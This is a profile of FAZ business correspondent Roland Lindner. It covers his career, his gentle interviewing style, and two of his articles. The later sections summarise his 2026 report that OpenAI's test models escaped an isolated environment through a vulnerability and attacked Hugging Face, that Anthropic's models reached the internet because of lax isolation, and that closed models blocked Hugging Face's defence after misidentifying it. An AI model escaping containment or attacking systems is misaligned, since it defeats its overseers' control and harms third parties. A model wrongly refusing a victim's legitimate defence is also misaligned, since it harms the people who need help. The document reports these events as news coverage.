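# Roland Lindner, US business correspondent of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

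## His career and working methods, from profiles and an interview

Roland Lindner is the US business correspondent of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily based in Frankfurt. He has spent most of his career in New York, writing about American business. The main public account of that career is Tyto's *Roland Lindner, FAZ*, a short text that accompanies his episode of the podcast Following Up. Tyto is a PR agency that works for technology companies in Europe, so some parts of the text are easier to trust than others.

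The FAZ dates from 1949 and comes out six times a week. A press-clipping service put its circulation at 197,276 in June 2024, in the header to its copy of *Amerikas zweifelhafte Zölle* (2024), a FAZ interview about American tariffs. In *Marktwirtschaft schreiben* (2019), a history of the FAZ's business department up to 1992, the historian Maximilian Kutzner says circulation is a poor guide to the paper's influence. He classes the FAZ as a *Leitmedium*, or leading medium, because of its prestige, how often others cite it and how many decision-makers use it, and he thinks it still has that standing among people who run companies and ministries. An American company that wants to reach German managers therefore has good reason to talk to the FAZ's correspondent.

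An FAZ business correspondent abroad can cover the economies of whole countries, while a reporter at home might cover a single industry. Lindner's colleague Christian Schubert has been in Rome since 2021 and covers mostly business and economics in Italy and Greece, along with broader European questions, according to Delphi Economic Forum's *Christian Schubert*. Lindner's long stay in New York is not unusual compared with other correspondents' postings. Schubert spent 17 years in Paris before Rome, and Kutzner mentions a business correspondent, Hans Herbert Götz, who covered Brussels from 1963 to 1975.

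### Training, posts and dates

Tyto says Lindner had been a journalist for almost 30 years when it interviewed him. Tyto had little to gain by misstating that figure, his job title or the city he works in. But it did not date the interview, so it is unclear when his career began.

The order of the podcast's episodes suggests that Lindner almost certainly spoke to Tyto before 30 October 2024. His conversation is the third of six in the first series of Following Up, a strand of Tyto's *Without Borders*. The podcast directory Castbox lists that series before the next one, about Dutch company founders. In the third episode of the founders' series, a guest from the Dutch embassy in London talks about a British Autumn Budget that the government had yet to announce. Apple's list dates the last two episodes of the founders' series to 25 February and 11 March 2025, so the budget is almost certainly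 the one of 30 October 2024. Lindner probably spoke to Tyto a good while before that day, since five other episodes came between his and the embassy guest's. The lists don't give an earliest date.

If the interview took place in 2024, almost 30 years in journalism means Lindner started in roughly the mid-1990s, or earlier if the interview was earlier. He may have joined the FAZ after that and moved to New York later still, but Tyto gives neither year. "Most of his career" should mean more than half of it, so by the time of the interview he had probably been in New York for about 15 years, and possibly much longer.

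Tyto's podcast blurb doesn't mention a university, field of study, journalism school or traineeship, nor any employer before the FAZ or earlier post within it. It also lists no books or prizes, but a blurb can easily omit these, so their absence is weak evidence that he has none.

The FAZ's business journalists have come in by different routes, so these gaps can't be safely filled from what is typical there. Schubert trained at the Cologne School of Journalism, took a master's degree in economics and joined the paper in 1993. Carsten Knop, now one of the FAZ's four publishers, did his traineeship at the paper itself and then reported on business from Düsseldorf, New York and San Francisco, according to *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung GmbH*, a profile of the company and its owners. A better source would be the FAZ's series of staff biographies, *Sie redigieren und schreiben die Frankfurter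 Allgemeine*, which goes back to 1960 and covers the editors of each department. Kutzner used it for biographical data in his history. A recent edition could well give Lindner's training and the year he joined.

### How he works

Lindner's typical workday begins at 5 a.m. For most of the year that is 11 a.m. in Frankfurt, which would leave him the German afternoon to deal with the newsroom. That may be why he starts so early, but Tyto does not give a reason.

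According to Tyto, Lindner does not always know where a story will go when he speaks to people. He thinks the best stories are unplanned and develop over time. More than half of his coverage is about technology, the area that interests him most, particularly the rise of AI, but the stories that stick with him have a strong human element. Tyto also promises to reveal how he decides whether a story is interesting, but the text does not explain this.

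Much of Tyto's audience works in PR, where a pitch normally comes with the story already worked out and an executive available for a quote. If Lindner really does prefer stories that nobody planned, such a pitch is at best a starting point for him, and a company that gives him an hour with its chief executive cannot be sure what article will result.

His preference is also in tension with another of his observations, that the news agenda has become faster during his years in the job. Lindner has had to learn to adapt, but Tyto does not explain what he changed. Another guest on Tyto's *Without Borders*, Eva Schram, covers financial markets for the Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper that publishes online first. She describes having to find a fresh angle on a big story as quickly as possible, so that her readers get something other outlets do not have. Lindner, who has a whole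 country's companies to watch, presumably feels some of the same pressure, which would leave him less time for stories that develop over time. How he divides his day between those stories and faster news is unknown.

According to Tyto, his interviewees include Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Sheryl Sandberg, for many years the second most senior executive at Facebook. Tyto does not say when the interviews took place or what they were about.

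Lindner finds that interviews go well when everyone feels at ease, and he avoids unnecessary questioning that might make a spokesperson uncomfortable. Tyto's text does not make clear whether putting executives at ease reduces his critical distance, which depends largely on what questioning he considers unnecessary.

On a generous reading, he leaves out only needling that would produce no information. People on their guard tend to stick to prepared lines, and a reporter hoping for an unplanned story needs them to go beyond those lines. He can still ask a hard question when the story requires one. His approach may even help, since an executive who has been talking freely for half an hour is less likely to fall back on a script.

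The less generous reading is that a reporter who depends on access may come to see only the questions that companies will tolerate as necessary. People as prominent as Gates and Bezos can choose who interviews them, and a journalist who makes them squirm may not get a second meeting. Over many years of covering the same subjects and companies, this could shift a reporter's judgment in a way the reporter would find hard to notice. Tyto's text contains no evidence that this has happened to Lindner, but his own description of his method could not rule it out, however honest it was.

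Tyto's interests also matter most on this point. The agency made the series partly to explain best practice in pitching and how companies, PR professionals and journalists can work "in partnership to achieve excellent media results". The opening episode, *Following Up* with Mike Moore of the technology site TechRadar Pro, includes tips for PR consultants. In a later episode with the French freelance journalist Sophy Caulier, Tyto presents her scoop about Steve Jobs returning to Apple as an example of good reporting "rather than aggressive digging". The agency has therefore praised a gentle manner in journalists at least twice. Lindner may well hold the view Tyto attributes to him, but it comes from a longer conversation, and an agency that represents companies journalists report on had a reason to include that part in its summary.

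The word "unnecessary" may not be Lindner's, either. Tyto quotes Schram directly on what she wants from a spokesperson but only paraphrases him, so the agency could have softened or sharpened what he said. His published interviews would be much better evidence, because they would show what he asked Gates, Bezos or Sandberg and what he wrote when they avoided the question.

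## What his articles cover, and the growing place of AI companies

Tyto says that technology makes up more than half of Lindner's coverage and that the rise of AI is a particular interest. The share is presumably his own rough estimate, not a count of his articles. The interview it comes from almost certainly dates from before the end of October 2024, so it can't show how much he has written about AI companies since then. The share also covers technology as a whole, so an article on job cuts at Google counts as much as one on ChatGPT, and Tyto gives no separate figure for AI.

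Two of his signed FAZ articles, from October 2022 and August 2026, are on Watching America, a website that translates foreign articles about the United States into English and prints the originals below. Both are about technology companies, which fits the estimate but is only weak evidence for it. If only a third of a reporter's articles were about technology, two picked at random would both be about technology one time in nine. Watching America also presumably doesn't pick at random, since it needs articles that Americans will want to read.

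The 2022 article doesn't mention AI, while the 2026 article is almost entirely about it. His work may have shifted toward AI, but two articles are too few to tell. He may have written about AI many times before 2022, and he may have written mostly about other industries, such as carmakers and banks, in August 2026. Both articles also come from late in his career, so they don't show what he covered in his first 25 years as a journalist.

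### Google and Meta in 2022

*Valley of the Pampered* (Lindner, 2022) describes a change of mood in Silicon Valley. The FAZ published it on 2 October 2022 as "Tal der Verhätschelten". Google, Facebook and other technology companies had long been desperate for staff, so they offered free gourmet canteens and generous benefits. Then business weakened at many of them, and revenue at Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell for the first time. Hiring freezes and layoffs followed. Chief executives made clear that they would put more pressure on their staff, and Lindner concludes that the balance of power had shifted rapidly against employees.

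The article starts with weak business results, then turns to the people affected and the bargaining position of employers and staff. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months later, so Lindner was writing about these companies just before the AI boom.

The piece is three short paragraphs long and quotes nobody. The English version mistranslates a sentence that bears on Lindner's own view. It says chief executives are "catching on to the fact" that entitlement has become pervasive in their companies, which would mean that Lindner agrees with them. In the German, they "lassen durchblicken", or hint, that it has. Lindner is therefore reporting the executives' complaint about spoiled and uncommitted staff.

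He doesn't dispute the complaint, though, and he includes no reply from an employee. The headline makes fun of the staff rather than their bosses, but editors often write headlines, so it is weak evidence of his sympathies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

*America's AI Dilemma* (Lindner, 2026), published on 5 August 2026 as "Das amerikanische KI-Dilemma", covers several weeks of bad news for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The article does not quote anyone.

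OpenAI and Anthropic first faced bad news commercially, when Moonshot AI, a young Chinese company, presented a model with capabilities comparable to theirs. Both American companies then had to admit that their AI systems had unintentionally carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

Lindner distinguishes between the two incidents. Anthropic had meant to cut the models it was testing off from the internet but failed to do so, which left them able to reach their hacking targets. He attributes this to plain sloppiness. OpenAI's models started in an isolated environment, but they found a security vulnerability, used it to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lindner considers this case closer to the nightmare of an AI out of control.

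When Hugging Face then turned to closed AI systems for help, they misidentified it as the hacker and blocked its attempts to fend off the attack. Presumably a request to analyse an attack looks a lot like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face had to use an open Chinese model instead.

That detail leads Lindner to the dispute between open and closed models. Anyone can download an open model and modify it, while the developer of a closed model strictly controls access. Supporters of open models argue that openness lets many experts look for weaknesses. Opponents reply that it also makes attacks easier. Lindner finds both positions understandable.

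The Hugging Face case seems to support the argument for open models, and for more than the reason he gives. The victim needed an open model to defend itself, and the attack came from models under their developer's control. But this is a single case, and it doesn't refute the opponents' main argument, because an open model that doesn't block a defender may not block an attacker either.

Lindner looks at who gains from each answer to the technical question and doesn't try to settle it himself. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly make their money from closed models, so they have an obvious incentive to promote them. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Microsoft belong to a coalition that publicly backed open models. Their motives are harder to explain, because both have close partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lindner guesses that they care more about having the broadest possible AI ecosystem. He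 doesn't explain why, but Nvidia at least can sell chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, whoever designed it.

The incidents are also financial news, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Lindner says only that the coalition's move came at a bad moment for them. Investors would have reason to worry that customers may stop paying for closed models if they can download something comparable, and that a company that loses control of its own tests could face lawsuits or new rules.

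A reporter on American companies can end up covering AI safety as part of ordinary business reporting. Lindner's 2022 article moves from falling revenue to executives and their staff, and his 2026 article moves from a new competitor and two planned share sales to hacking and government policy. Danger is the most striking part of the later article, but most of Lindner's analysis is about money and what the government will do.

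He is also fairly hard on the companies. He accuses Anthropic of sloppiness and tells readers to look for the commercial interests behind positions that companies present as matters of principle. Tyto's account of his considerate manner in interviews left open whether he goes easy on firms whose executives he needs to talk to. This article contains no interviews, so it doesn't show what he asks executives in person, but here at least he was willing to criticise their companies in print.

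### His views on regulation

The 2026 article is not labelled as commentary, but it is signed and Lindner makes several judgements in his own voice, so it is reasonable to treat those as his views.

The dilemma in the headline is the US government's. President Donald Trump had tried to regulate AI as little as possible, mainly to avoid weakening the United States in its competition with China. Moonshot's success would normally be an argument for keeping to that policy even more firmly, but the cyberattacks are an argument for more regulation.

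Lindner leans towards the second argument, a little more clearly in German than in English. In the English translation, the missteps "also" strengthen the case for tighter regulation, which makes the two arguments roughly equal. In the German, they are "eher" ("rather") a reason for stricter regulation, though he does not go as far as demanding new laws. He adds that the split within the industry shows there are no easy answers.

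Lindner does believe that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 prompted the government to start acting. The model is so good at finding software vulnerabilities that it could help hackers as well as defenders. The government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos, and Trump issued an executive order providing for more oversight of the industry. Lindner describes that oversight as rather loose.

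Lindner doesn't say which rules he wants, and the choice is hard because the two incidents he distinguishes call for different ones. Requiring companies to isolate the models they test, and checking that they do, would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake. OpenAI had already isolated its models, and they got out anyway. Preventing that would take stronger containment or limits on testing such models at all, and Lindner doesn't discuss either.
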